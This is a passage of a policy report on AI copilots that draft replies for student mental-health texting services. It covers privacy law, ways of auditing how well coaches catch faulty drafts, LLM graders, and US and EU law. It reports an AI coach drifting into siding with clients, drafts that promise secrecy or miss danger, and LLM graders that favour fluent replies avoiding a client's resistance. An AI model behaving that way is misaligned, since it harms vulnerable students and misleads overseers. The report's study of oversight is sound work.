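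Three US federal laws are relevant to these services: FERPA for education records, HIPAA for health records and COPPA for data that online services collect from children. Common Sense Media reports that Sonar and Alongside comply with FERPA and COPPA and have privacy agreements with schools. This offers some reassurance, though Common Sense Media is a reviewer rather than a regulator.

Which law applies may also depend on how the student got the service. A 15-year-old in Ohio might get Sonar from her school, while her friend gets it from a children's hospital. They could text the same coach about the same problem but have different rights over their messages. Before signing, a district should ask the vendor to state in the contract which laws it applies. The contract should also say whether the messages become part of the student's school record and whether parents could demand to read them,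 which matters most to students who are writing about their parents.

No service can promise a minor complete secrecy. Akron Children's tells families that Sonar is private unless there is a serious safety concern, in which case staff may call an emergency contact or involve the hospital's clinicians. In Marysville, Michigan, a high-school student told Sonar about suicidal thoughts within weeks after the service arrived. Parents and administrators learned of it immediately, and the school got the student help. The exception should work this way, but "serious safety concern" is vague to a teenager. Before sending a first message, students should know whether mentioning cutting, drinking or being hit at home could lead to a phone call, and to whom.

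### Whether messages train the AI

Half of the counsellors Pham and colleagues interviewed raised confidentiality. They were reassured to hear that client data stayed confidential and wasn't used to train the AI, and clients might have wanted the same assurance.

It is less clear whether Sonar trains models on students' messages. Jargon reported that Sonar's AI had learned teenagers' favourite emojis from earlier chats, which could mean that Sonar trained a model on those chats, or only that someone noticed a pattern and added it to the AI's instructions. The difference matters because a company can delete a student's chats from its database, but it is much harder to remove what a model has learned from them. Schools should ask about both kinds of deletion, and whether the makers of the underlying models can use the messages for training.

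Researchers may read the messages as well. Shah and colleagues ran the crisis-line conversations through an OpenAI model, and OpenAI agreed not to retain the data. An ethics board decided that the work didn't count as human subjects research. These are reasonable protections, and the study was worth doing, but an AI still processed the messages of 250 people who had said they didn't want one.

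## Auditing the responder and the AI together

An audit also requires someone to read students' messages, so it should at least measure how often students receive a bad reply, which is what matters most to them. Testing the language model alone can't measure this, because students read what the coach sends after reviewing the model's draft, and she may repair a bad draft, miss the problem or make a good draft worse.

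Suppose that 1% of vendor A's drafts are seriously wrong and its coaches miss 80% of those, while 2% of vendor B's drafts are seriously wrong and its coaches miss 30%. Students would receive eight bad replies per 1,000 from A and six from B, but a school that compared only the drafts would choose A.

Model tests are still worth running, because a company can put thousands of invented conversations through its software before any student uses it. But these tests can't show what happens when a coach who habitually deletes the closing question from drafts deletes one that was important to ask.

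### The records an audit needs

To find out what went wrong in a conversation, an auditor has to reconstruct what the coach had on her screen when she replied.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft, including discarded ones | How often the model was wrong | Whether the coach noticed |
| The text sent | Whether the mistake reached the student | Why the coach kept or changed the wording |
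| Time the draft was on screen | Whether the coach had time to read it | Whether she read it |
| Flags, and when they appeared | Whether she had a warning before replying | Whether she would have seen the danger unaided |
| Summary and guidance shown | What information she had | Which parts she used |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the flag threshold | Whether a fault began with an update | Whether something else changed that week |
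| Number of open chats | How busy she was | How demanding the other chats were |
| What happened to the student | Whether she kept texting, got help or came to harm | Whether the reply made the difference |

The log has to keep the summary as the coach saw it. If the copilot later adds Dani's sentence about cleaning his room to the summary, an auditor who opens the updated version will wonder how the coach missed it.

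The audit should also record rejected drafts separately from drafts the coach sent unchanged. Otherwise, readers have to guess the acceptance rate, as they do with the Indian crisis-line study.

Outcomes are the hardest to record, because a student who stops texting may feel better or may have given up on the service. If a service erases messages 60 days after a student closes an account, as Sonar typically did, a yearly audit would also miss most of the conversations with students who left, including any who left because of a bad reply. Auditing more often seems better than keeping messages longer, which would be worse for privacy.

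### What acceptance rates and review times can reveal

Acceptance rates and review times cost almost nothing to collect, but they say little about quality by themselves. They become more useful alongside a clinician's judgement of the drafts. Suppose that clinicians read a random sample and judge 2% of drafts seriously wrong, and that one coach sends 990 of her 1,000 drafts unchanged. About 20 of those drafts were probably bad, and she changed or discarded only ten drafts altogether. Even if every change fixed a bad draft, she still sent about ten bad ones. In general,

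share of bad drafts missed ≥ 1 − (drafts changed or discarded ÷ bad drafts)

For this coach, the result is at least 50%. If she had sent 900 drafts unchanged, the formula would give no useful limit, because her 100 changes could have fixed all 20 bad drafts or none of them. A very high acceptance rate can therefore expose poor checking, but a moderate one can't show that checking is good. (The 2% is an average, and a coach with easier conversations may get better drafts.)

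A very short review time rules out careful reading, but a long one doesn't prove that the coach read the draft carefully. If a coach's typical review time drops suddenly, it's worth asking her why. Making review time or edit rate a target would be a mistake, because coaches could meet it by letting the draft sit on the screen or adding a comma.

### How a seeded-error test works

A seeded-error test directly measures how well a coach checks the AI's drafts. Clinicians invent students with realistic histories and prepare a draft reply to each. Most of the drafts are sound, but some contain a known fault, such as a promise of secrecy, advice meant for adults, or a sympathetic reply that overlooks the student's mention of somebody else's pills. The coach answers these students with her usual number of chats open, and the software sends her replies only to the testers.

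The testers should count a fault as caught only if the reply no longer contains it. Many of the doctors in Biro's experiment edited a faulty draft but still sent the error, so counting edits would have made them look more careful than they were. The testers should also track what happens to the sound drafts, because a coach who rejected every draft would catch every fault but throw away a lot of good work.

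Suppose that a service shows its coaches 50 faulty drafts and they catch 40, or 80%. With so few drafts, the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of faulty drafts (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If 2% of live drafts are seriously wrong and coaches catch them as well as they did in the test, students would receive about two to seven bad replies per 1,000.

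A range this wide makes comparisons difficult. If coaches catch 34 of 50 after a software update, the fall from 80% to 68% could easily be chance. Ranking coaches who had seen only five faulty drafts each would be even less fair, since one miss would lower a coach's catch rate by 20 percentage points.

A service that reported only the 80% average could also hide how often its coaches fail to ask about danger. The 40 catches might consist of 24 out of 25 false statements (96%) but only 16 out of 25 missing questions (64%).

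The test takes little of the coaches' time. If one draft in ten is faulty, they have to review 500 drafts, which takes about five and a half hours at 40 seconds each. Shared among ten coaches, that is a little over half an hour per person.

### The precedent in airport security

Airports have run tests like this for decades. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, June 2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing software that showed baggage screeners fictional images of guns and other threats at random during their shifts and recorded how they responded. The technique, known as threat image projection, typically adds a fictional item to between 1% and 4% of bags.

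*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes messages that appear immediately when a screener detects a projected threat, misses one or raises an alarm over a bag without one. Its findings favour pooling the data when assessing individual screeners, which supports the same caution about ranking coaches.

The projected images may also improve the performance they are used to measure. Screeners detect fewer threats when threats are rare. The images make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback they seldom get from real bags. Coaches might likewise check better while testing continues, so a service should keep testing even after it publishes a good score.

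According to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the European Union also limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over that period. Coaches review drafts for whole shifts, but they also have conversations, which may keep them more alert than inspecting X-ray images would.

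The biggest difference from baggage screening is that everyone can agree whether a projected gun was in the bag, while clinicians may disagree about whether a gentle reply to a sad student should have asked about suicide. Seeded tests should therefore use drafts with faults that several clinicians have independently judged serious.

### Testing coaches without harming students

The safest test takes place in a training session, where a faulty draft can't reach a real student, but coaches know somebody is watching. Placing an invented student among a coach's live chats is more realistic, but it takes her attention away from real students. A service that does this should avoid its busiest hours and withdraw the test if a real conversation becomes dangerous. Putting a faulty draft into a real student's chat and relying on software to block it would be much harder to justify, because a single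 failure could hurt the student.

Live tests carry another risk. A coach who knows that some of her students are invented may wonder whether a frightening message is real, and answer a suicidal teenager a little less urgently. The service can reduce this risk by telling coaches about each test as soon as it ends and using crisis scenarios only in training sessions.

Coaches should agree to the testing in advance and know what the service will do with the results, even if they don't know when the tests will happen. If a contractor can lose shifts over a few misses, she has a reason to reject good drafts, share the answers with colleagues or hide her mistakes. A volunteer who misses a suicide warning in a test may also need someone to talk to afterwards, even though the student was fictional.

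### What 300 good replies prove

Seeded tests measure how many known errors coaches catch, but to measure how many bad replies students receive, clinicians have to read a random sample of real replies along with the conversations around them.

Suppose auditors read a random sample of 300 replies and find none harmful. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The sample therefore supports only the claim that the rate is probably below 1%, not that it is zero. If the service sends 10,000 replies a month, up to about 100 harmful ones would still be consistent with this result.

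If clinicians review a sample of n replies and find none harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 replies with no harm found. This assumes that clinicians recognise every harmful reply they read. If they recognise only 60%, the limit after 300 such replies rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

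Clinicians disagree about which AI replies are good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. The psychiatrists' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (close to 1 when raters agree and close to 0 when they don't), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers typically treat as the minimum. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had coherent but different priorities, such as safety, keeping the person engaged and respecting culture.

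This is a problem for any audit, because a service could improve its reported safety by choosing more lenient reviewers. It could instead have two clinicians read every reply and publish both results. If one marks three of 300 replies as harmful and the other marks nine, with two in common, the service would report that two replies were marked harmful by both clinicians and ten by at least one. Narrow questions, such as whether the reply promised secrecy, should produce more agreement than a general rating of safety.

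### Language models as graders

Having a language model grade every conversation is much cheaper than having clinicians read them all, and it could reveal patterns that a small sample would miss. But the models can grade too generously. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) compared four recent models with 15 counselling experts. Each model graded 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which AI played both the counsellor and the client. Between eight and ten of the experts graded each session.

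The published figures imply that the experts rated the sessions' overall quality at about 2.95 out of 5 on average, while the models' averages ranged from about 4.1 to 4.9. A service that relied on one of these models could report excellent counselling where experts saw mediocre counselling. Subtracting a point or two from every score wouldn't fix this, because Claude Opus 4.8 overrated overall quality but almost exactly matched the experts on how well the counsellor worked in partnership with the client. Models that scored the same transcript consistently weren't necessarily closer to the experts.

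Language-model graders may also give high scores to replies with the faults that a tired coach would overlook. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), a study of 19 AI counsellors, found that such graders favoured fluent replies that avoided a client's resistance over replies that dealt with it. A pleasant message to Josie about chemistry could therefore score well.

High agreement rates can also be misleading. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on 100 counselling dialogues with those of two experts. The model agreed with the experts in roughly 78% to 87% of cases and caught more than 91% of the replies they considered harmful. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. For example, if two graders agree 80% of the time and would agree 70% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. Chance agreement is high when most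 examples are harmful, as they probably were in this test, because a grader can then reach high agreement by objecting to nearly everything.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested how graders judge chatbots' replies about suicide. GPT-4o and clinicians disagreed in 232 ratings, some of them widely. In the most common mismatch, about a fifth of the total, GPT-4o rated a reply as having a high potential for harm where a clinician rated it as best practice. This would waste clinicians' time, but it's safer than rating a harmful reply as best practice.

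Services sometimes hope to solve these problems with a jury of three or more models, whose verdicts they combine by majority vote or averaging. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites earlier studies in which juries outperformed single models. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that averaging can mislead on clinical safety, because the models' disagreements follow a pattern and one model may judge the most dangerous cases very differently from the rest. It also notes that models tend to favour text from their own family. A service should therefore avoid grading its drafts with the model that wrote them.

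The sensible use of a grader is to suggest which conversations clinicians should read. The published harm rate should come from the clinicians.

### Grow Therapy's three layers

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians, combines most of these methods. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, September 2026) describes ten months of this work, covering 352,649 conversations. The company's AI coach talks directly to therapy clients between sessions, without a person approving its messages. That makes it a chatbot with a human on the loop rather than a copilot, which would also need the tests of human checking described above.

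Psychologists wrote the AI's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. Before launch, the company tests the AI on simulated clients, including one who asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking too much of his medication. Staff and an outside security firm also try to trick the AI into breaking its rules.

Live monitoring uses a separate language model to check clients' messages for signs of danger. If the concern is mild, the AI asks about safety and offers resources. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis contacts and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. The monitoring looks mainly for danger in clients' messages, so it could easily miss a bad reply to an ordinary complaint about a friend.

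The continuous review is meant to catch those replies. A language model scores every conversation, and clinicians read some of them. They prioritize safety alerts, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of conversations the software didn't flag.

Clinicians found two faults this way. The safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The AI was also siding with clients in their conflicts with other people as it accumulated the clients' version of events over many messages, so the company gave it less of the earlier conversation. Scult and colleagues report that both changes worked, but give no figures.

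A student service should be careful about copying the second remedy. A copilot with a shorter memory might be less likely to agree that Josie's mother is impossible, but it would also be less likely to connect Dani's clean room with what he wrote in October.

The account is useful because it names real faults and explains how the company found them, but it is weaker evidence that the scheme keeps people safe. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and the other collaborates with it on research. The account doesn't say how many conversations clinicians read or how many harmful replies they found. It reports that 61.9% of conversations ended with more positive or hopeful language from the client, but an AI that takes the client's side could produce that too.

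Scult and colleagues also say that clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations that the software had rated poorly as in the others, and that the ratings captured "a substantial proportion" of the problems. The four-to-one ratio alone can't establish the second claim, because the proportion captured also depends on the share of conversations flagged, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose that the software flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, and that clinicians would find problems in 20% of those and 5% of the rest. There would be 100 faulty conversations in the flagged group and 475 in the unflagged group, so clinicians who read only the flagged ones would miss 83% of the faulty conversations. If the software flagged 3,000 instead, they would miss about 37%. The paper's random sample is therefore essential, because it shows which problems the ratings miss.

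### Should a person approve every message?

Scult and colleagues argue that requiring a clinician to approve every AI message fails at scale and may even make care less safe. They cite research on vigilance and would prefer clinicians to focus on the conversations most likely to need them.

This is a strong argument against treating approval as proof of safety, but a weaker one for removing the person from a service like Sonar's. Grow Therapy's AI answers clients when no therapist is available, so having a person approve each reply would mean long waits or many more staff. Sonar already has a coach in the conversation, and if she stopped approving replies, students would be texting a chatbot instead of a person. Clinicians who review flagged conversations afterwards have an easier task, because problems are more common in them, but by then the client has read the reply.

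Pham and colleagues defend keeping a person in the conversation for a different reason. They are answering critics of human approval in general, not Grow Therapy, and say these critics often overlook what clients want. In their view, people in crisis who choose a human counsellor are "owed a clinician who is engaged, competent, and present". Yet they also suspect that counsellors become less engaged when asked to approve complete drafts, which would give students less of the human contact they came for.

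The safety of each message is a separate matter from whether a student wants to talk to a person. Suppose a trial found eight bad replies per 1,000 from coaches with a copilot and five from a closely monitored chatbot. The chatbot would be safer per message, but it wouldn't meet a student's request to talk to a person. If the results were reversed, some students might still prefer a chatbot because they were too embarrassed to tell an adult. Neither paper reports such a trial. Pham and colleagues didn't test an AI working alone, and Scult and colleagues didn't compare their scheme with approval of every message.

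Pham and colleagues suggest offering an AI to clients willing to talk to one, with a human available if needed, and a counsellor to everyone else. With fewer clients to answer, the counsellors could use AI for hints and training instead of complete drafts. Pham and colleagues present this as an open question, and it would be harder to do well with students. A 14-year-old may pick the chatbot because the queue for a coach is 40 minutes long, rather than because she prefers it. She may also start by talking about homework and then mention that she wants to die, so the service would need enough coaches for one to take over at once.

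Until somebody runs the comparison, a student service that promises a human responder should keep one in the conversation and audit the responder's work for bad AI suggestions that they might have approved. The transcript reviews by Sonar's clinicians could be part of this audit.

### Recommendations for Sonar

Common Sense Media considers human review to be Sonar's greatest strength, but wants the company to guard against automation bias. It recommends training coaches on common AI errors, giving them incentives to catch and correct flawed suggestions, and regularly reviewing logs of their copilot use.

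These are good recommendations, though they leave the difficult details to Sonar. An incentive based on the number of corrections would reward unnecessary editing. Rewarding coaches for catching deliberately planted errors would work better, if they also lost credit for making sound drafts worse. Clinicians reviewing the logs would need to read whole conversations, because comparing the draft with the reply would not reveal a question missing from both.

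The assessors also want Sonar to document and publish its escalation protocols. Elsewhere they credit the company with well-documented protocols, so the main gap may be publication. They advise schools to ask any vendor for its escalation thresholds, expected response times and procedures for transferring students to local care, and for evidence that somebody has tested them. For Alongside, they recommend an audit of how the software assigns risk levels, and human review before anyone can downgrade an alert about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder.

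### Outside auditors and reports of mistakes

An outside auditor has less reason than the company to overlook bad results. Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* compares the group's approach to independent crash tests for cars. The group consults specialists to set standards, has people test products in realistic and hostile conversations, and then automates some of the tests with partner organisations.

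This approach tests the coach and the AI together, because the tester receives what a student would receive. But outside testers can't see the drafts, so an auditor needs the service's logs to measure how much the coach's review contributes. The auditor should also draw the random sample and write the seeded errors, because a company that chose its own could make the test easier to pass.

Audits happen only occasionally, so services also need a way to report mistakes between them. Suppose a coach notices on Monday that a colleague told a student on Saturday, "This stays between us." The service should preserve the log, have a clinician check on the student, correct the promise, and then search for it in other chats. If the company had changed the copilot's instructions on Friday, dozens of students might have received the same promise, and the service could use the record of software versions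 to trace it to that change.

Coaches should also report the faulty drafts they catch. These reports are likely to outnumber harmful replies and give an earlier warning. The count will probably rise when reporting becomes easier, so a school shouldn't assume the vendor with the fewest reports is the safest. There is also little pressure to make failures public. Common Sense Media says the market for AI therapy apps has no mechanism for this, and legal duties to audit or report vary.

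No student service appears to have published an audit of how well its responders check AI drafts. Alongside has an outcome study, an implementation trial, an attendance study and its own framework for judging chats, but it has no coach approvals to audit. Users in a six-week pilot run by Sonar reported better mood and functioning, but neither the pilot nor Sonar's outcome figures from schools measure how many bad drafts its coaches send.

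Sonar may already have some of the missing information. Common Sense Media reports that the company runs structured safety tests with its coaches every week, but doesn't say what the tests involve. A school renewing its contract could ask whether the tests include faulty drafts and, if so, how many the coaches caught and how many chats they had open at the time.

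## Law, licensing and responsibility for a sent message

A school may also want to know who is responsible for a bad draft that a coach fails to catch. New state laws on AI in therapy only partly answer this. Legislators wrote them mostly with chatbots in mind, and it is often unclear how they apply to a message that software drafts and a person sends. There are many such laws to check. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts 33 health-related AI bills signed in 22 states in 2026.

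### Illinois and the licensed professional

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* took effect when the governor signed it on 1 August 2025. It lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative support, which includes scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it for supplementary support, which includes keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data on a client's progress, though they have to review the analysis. The professional keeps "full responsibility" for everything the system produces.

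In Illinois, supplementary support may not involve "therapeutic communication", which covers written empathy or reassurance for someone in distress. A draft reply to Josie fits that description, so on a strict reading, licensed professionals there may not have an AI write one.

But the Act also forbids AI from interacting "directly" with clients, and from generating therapeutic recommendations without the professional's review and approval. Those qualifications would make little sense if the Act already banned all AI help with therapeutic content. On this looser reading, the AI advises the counsellor and the counsellor writes to Josie. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, an autumn 2026 comparison of state laws, groups Illinois with states that allow AI recommendations once a clinician approves them. That favours the looser reading, though it doesn't discuss drafted messages.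 A cautious service would ask the state's licensing department before relying on the looser reading.

Illinois law seems more likely to prohibit risk flags than drafts. A licensed professional may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", and her approval makes no difference. Software that scores a text for suicidal thoughts seems to do that. A counsellor might therefore have to switch off the function most likely to alert her to danger, though she could still argue that drafts are allowed.

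Summaries look safer because they count as record-keeping. But if a session is "recorded or transcribed", the client must first receive written notice of the AI and its purpose, and consent separately from any general terms of use. This rule may cover only spoken sessions, or it may cover every student who texts, since a text conversation is already a written record.

### Nevada's stricter rule

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, restricts copilots much more tightly. Licensed providers may not use AI in connection with care they give directly to patients, except for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes. Providers who break the rule face discipline from their licensing board. Drafting a reply to a distressed client isn't an administrative task on any natural reading, so a provider who edited the AI's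 draft before sending it would still break the rule.

Providers must also independently review the accuracy of what the AI produces, but only for billing and notes on individual sessions. The duty doesn't cover "managing records", which is a separate item on the list of permitted tasks. A summary of six months of texts could count as either session notes or record management, so it is unclear whether the provider must review it. This may be a drafting slip, and a sensible provider would check the summary anyway.

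Under a separate section of the Act, a public school may not use AI to perform the mental-health duties of a school counsellor, school psychologist or school social worker. Staff may use AI for administrative support, or in line with a policy that the Act requires the state's education department to write.

The department could have used that policy to allow supervised drafting but chose not to. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel* (Wakefield, 2026), a memo from the state superintendent dated 8 April, prohibits using AI "to generate a response or advice for a student". It also prohibits using AI to score a student's likelihood of self-harm or to judge whether a journal entry sounds angry or depressed. Staff may use AI to condense a long meeting into action items, or to transcribe recorded notes if somebody validates the transcript. Of the rules discussed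 here, this is the only one that explicitly addresses drafted replies to students.

The Act also required a method by which the department could examine the accuracy and efficacy of any AI that staff use. The memo assigns this job to school districts, which must keep a register of approved tools and be able to show how they decided each tool was allowable. This lets districts move faster, but a small rural district is unlikely to have anyone who can test a summariser for omissions.

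How the memo applies is less clear when a district buys a texting service from an outside company. The coaches aren't school staff, so the memo may not cover them. But a parent could argue that the school is still using AI for a counsellor's duties and paying someone else to operate it.

### Utah's definition of a chatbot

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), usually called HB 452, regulate mental health chatbots without banning them. A chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a person first uses it, again after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the person asks. Its supplier may not sell users' health information, and each violation can cost up to $2,500. Suppliers that keep a compliant written policy have a defence against some claims, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)*.

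None of this appears to apply to a copilot. The codified text, reproduced in Utah LexGraph's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health*, covers only systems that simulate conversation and produce output "with limited or no human oversight". If a coach reads every draft and decides what to send, the oversight isn't obviously limited. But the law doesn't define "limited", and oversight by a coach who has six seconds per message might count. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) shows that Utah's general AI disclosure law has the same phrase in its definition, so that law probably doesn't cover copilots either.

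Utah advises human therapists on what to review rather than telling them in HB 452. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, which surveyed other states' rules, mentions a 54-page letter of best practices for therapists from Utah's Office of AI Policy.

### Colorado and the other laws of 2026

Colorado's law comes closest to describing a copilot. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* applies to anyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy in the state, and it took effect on 12 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*. These practitioners must review any output the AI produces as administrative or supplementary support. They may also let AI guide their counselling if they review and approve its therapeutic recommendations. The AI may communicate therapeutically with a client only while practitioner,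 client and AI are all taking part at the same time, so reading the exchange afterwards isn't enough.

A counsellor who approves each draft seems to meet both conditions, at least if the message counts as hers. If a regulator decided that the AI was communicating through her, she would have to show that she and the student were interacting "simultaneously". She could easily show this if Josie answered within a minute, but might not be able to if Josie answered after dinner.

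The table applies the four laws to a licensed counsellor who texts with students. The entries for Illinois and Colorado are interpretations that a court might reject.

| State | AI-drafted reply | AI summary | Risk flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Disputed; at best, allowed with approval | Allowed, perhaps only with separate consent | Probably barred |
| Nevada | Barred | Allowed for session notes, with an accuracy check | Barred |
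| Utah (HB 452) | Not covered if human oversight is more than "limited" | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | Probably allowed with review and approval | Allowed with review | No specific ban |

Maine's governor signed a similar law on 13 April 2026 (Maine Legislature, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The law firm Orrick says it bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from therapeutic communication with clients, but allows recommendations that the professional has approved. Rhode Island is stricter and, with limited exceptions, forbids therapists to use AI to "determine" recommendations or treatment plans, according to the National Law Review's comparison. Vermont's law of June 2026, quoted by Digital Health Insights, requires mental health services to come from a professional or be part of approved research. The California Board of Behavioral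 Sciences (2026) found that a bill proposed in Pennsylvania has almost the same definitions as the Illinois Act.

California's legislature passed a review-and-approval bill, SB 903, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, objecting that clinicians would have had to approve even routine screening results directly. The bill's author plans to reintroduce it. Newsom signed AB 1979, which applies from January 2027. It requires licensed providers to keep their independent professional judgement when AI informs care, as Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains.

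There is little sign of a federal rule. An executive order of December 2025 favours a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI. The New York law in that report restricts companion chatbots that talk with children, so it presumably does not cover a coach's texts.

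These laws also affect the research needed on copilots. Colorado and Maine exempt approved studies, and Colorado also exempts training with simulated clients. The Illinois Act has no research exemption, though a later state bill proposed a limited one. Without an exemption, a trial that gave AI drafts to half of a service's licensed counsellors might be illegal in Illinois.

### Whether coaching counts as therapy

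For a service like Sonar, nearly everything depends on this question. Sonar's "non-clinical" label helps, but it doesn't settle the matter.

Illinois defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. A coach who helps a student feel less anxious is arguably improving the student's mental health, and a company that advertises better mood among its users strengthens that argument. But a literal reading would also require yoga teachers to hold a licence, so a court would probably read the definition more narrowly. The Act exempts peer support only by people with lived experience of mental illness or recovery from substance use, so the exemption may not cover Sonar's coaches, whom the company selects for their degrees.

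If coaching is therapy, unlicensed coaches can't offer it in Illinois, with or without a copilot. If it isn't, the Act's limits on AI don't apply to them, because those limits cover only licensed professionals, and the responders with the least training would have the most freedom to send AI drafts.

Nevada's definition is narrower, covering the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illnesses and of emotional or behavioural disorders. But its list of providers includes people who counsel clients as part of their training for a licence, and many of Sonar's coaches are working towards one. If a coach's hours with students counted towards her licence, Nevada could treat her as a provider and forbid her to use AI drafts. A colleague whose hours did not count could still use them, even though neither coach could call herself a counsellor.

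Colorado's Act is the most lenient toward coaching services. It exempts tools that provide coaching, session summaries or safety planning, so long as they clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care and don't diagnose or treat disorders. The exemption is worded so loosely that a vendor could try to fit almost any drafting tool into it by calling the tool "coaching" and adding a disclaimer.

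### Three invented cases

Maria, a licensed counsellor at a private texting service, receives the draft that asks Josie about chemistry, changes the last word to "Friday" and sends it. In Colorado, she has probably complied with the law. In Illinois, her review and approval of the AI's words protect her only if the looser reading of the law is right. In Nevada, she has broken the law, even though her edit may have saved Josie's life, because the ban applies to using the AI, whatever the result. Utah's HB 452 doesn't cover her.

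Tyler, an unlicensed coach, sends the same draft unchanged after a glance. None of the four laws treats an unchanged draft differently from an edited one. In Illinois, the first question is whether his coaching counts as therapy. Colorado's coaching exemption may cover him if the service carries the right disclaimer. Nevada's rule for licensed providers doesn't apply to him unless he is a trainee, but Nevada also bars the company from offering an AI "specifically programmed" to give a user what would be professional care if a person provided it. The company would argue that Tyler, not Josie, is the AI's user, and that a person did provide the care.

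If Tyler held a licence, a regulator would face the harder problem of deciding whether his glance at the draft counted as a review. The regulator could establish from the service's logs that he had the draft on screen for two seconds. The Illinois and Colorado laws require "review and approval" in some situations, but neither defines how much reading that takes. Doctors in Biro's experiment approved faulty drafts while apparently reviewing them.

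In the third case, Denise, a social worker at a Nevada public school, reads an AI summary of her notes on Dani before meeting him. The summary leaves out what he once told her about cleaning his room. She is allowed to use AI to organise notes, so the summary itself is probably legal. Under Wakefield's memo, licensed professionals are legally responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated notes. Every sentence in this summary is accurate, but it is unclear whether an omission makes a note inaccurate. Omissions are the most common serious fault in AI summaries. If Denise worked from the summary alone, a court might not need to settle this point, because it could instead ask whether a careful social worker would have opened her own notes.

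### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The American laws mostly put the duty to review on the professional. Article 14 of the EU AI Act starts with the company that builds a high-risk system. The company must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

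Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system makes recommendations for a person to act on, as a drafting copilot does. Awareness is a modest requirement, and training didn't fully protect the Pakistani doctors from the bias. The design duty could achieve more if regulators interpreted it to cover the time a responder has for each draft. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A service that gave one coach 30 busy chats would struggle to show that she had the necessary support.

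All of this applies only to high-risk systems, and a copilot that just drafts and summarises probably isn't one. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, grading, placement and exam monitoring, but not counselling. Its entry on emotion recognition concerns biometric data such as faces and voices, not ordinary text. A copilot that flags risk is more likely to count as high-risk, because the list includes systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for emergency services. A copilot could also qualify as a medical device if its maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment, and many such devices are high-risk under the Act.

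The EU has postponed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What professional bodies ask

A licensing board or court may use a professional body's guidance to judge what a careful practitioner would have done, even though the guidance isn't law. According to Scult and colleagues, the American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance emphasises substantive oversight by clinicians. They cite it while arguing against approval of every message, which is consistent because close study of a sample can also be substantive oversight.

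Nevada's professional association for social workers, NASW-NV, urges members in *AI regulation in Nevada* to explain any administrative use of AI in their consent forms, although state law doesn't expressly require it. School counsellors look to the American School Counselor Association and licensed counsellors to the American Counseling Association, so a district can't assume that psychologists' guidance covers everyone it employs. An unlicensed coach may belong to no professional body, in which case her standards come from the company's training and her contract.

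### Who may answer for a harmful reply

Fines and licensing penalties don't compensate a student. To win compensation in the United States, a family would typically have to show that somebody owed the student reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused the harm. Four parties might face such a claim.

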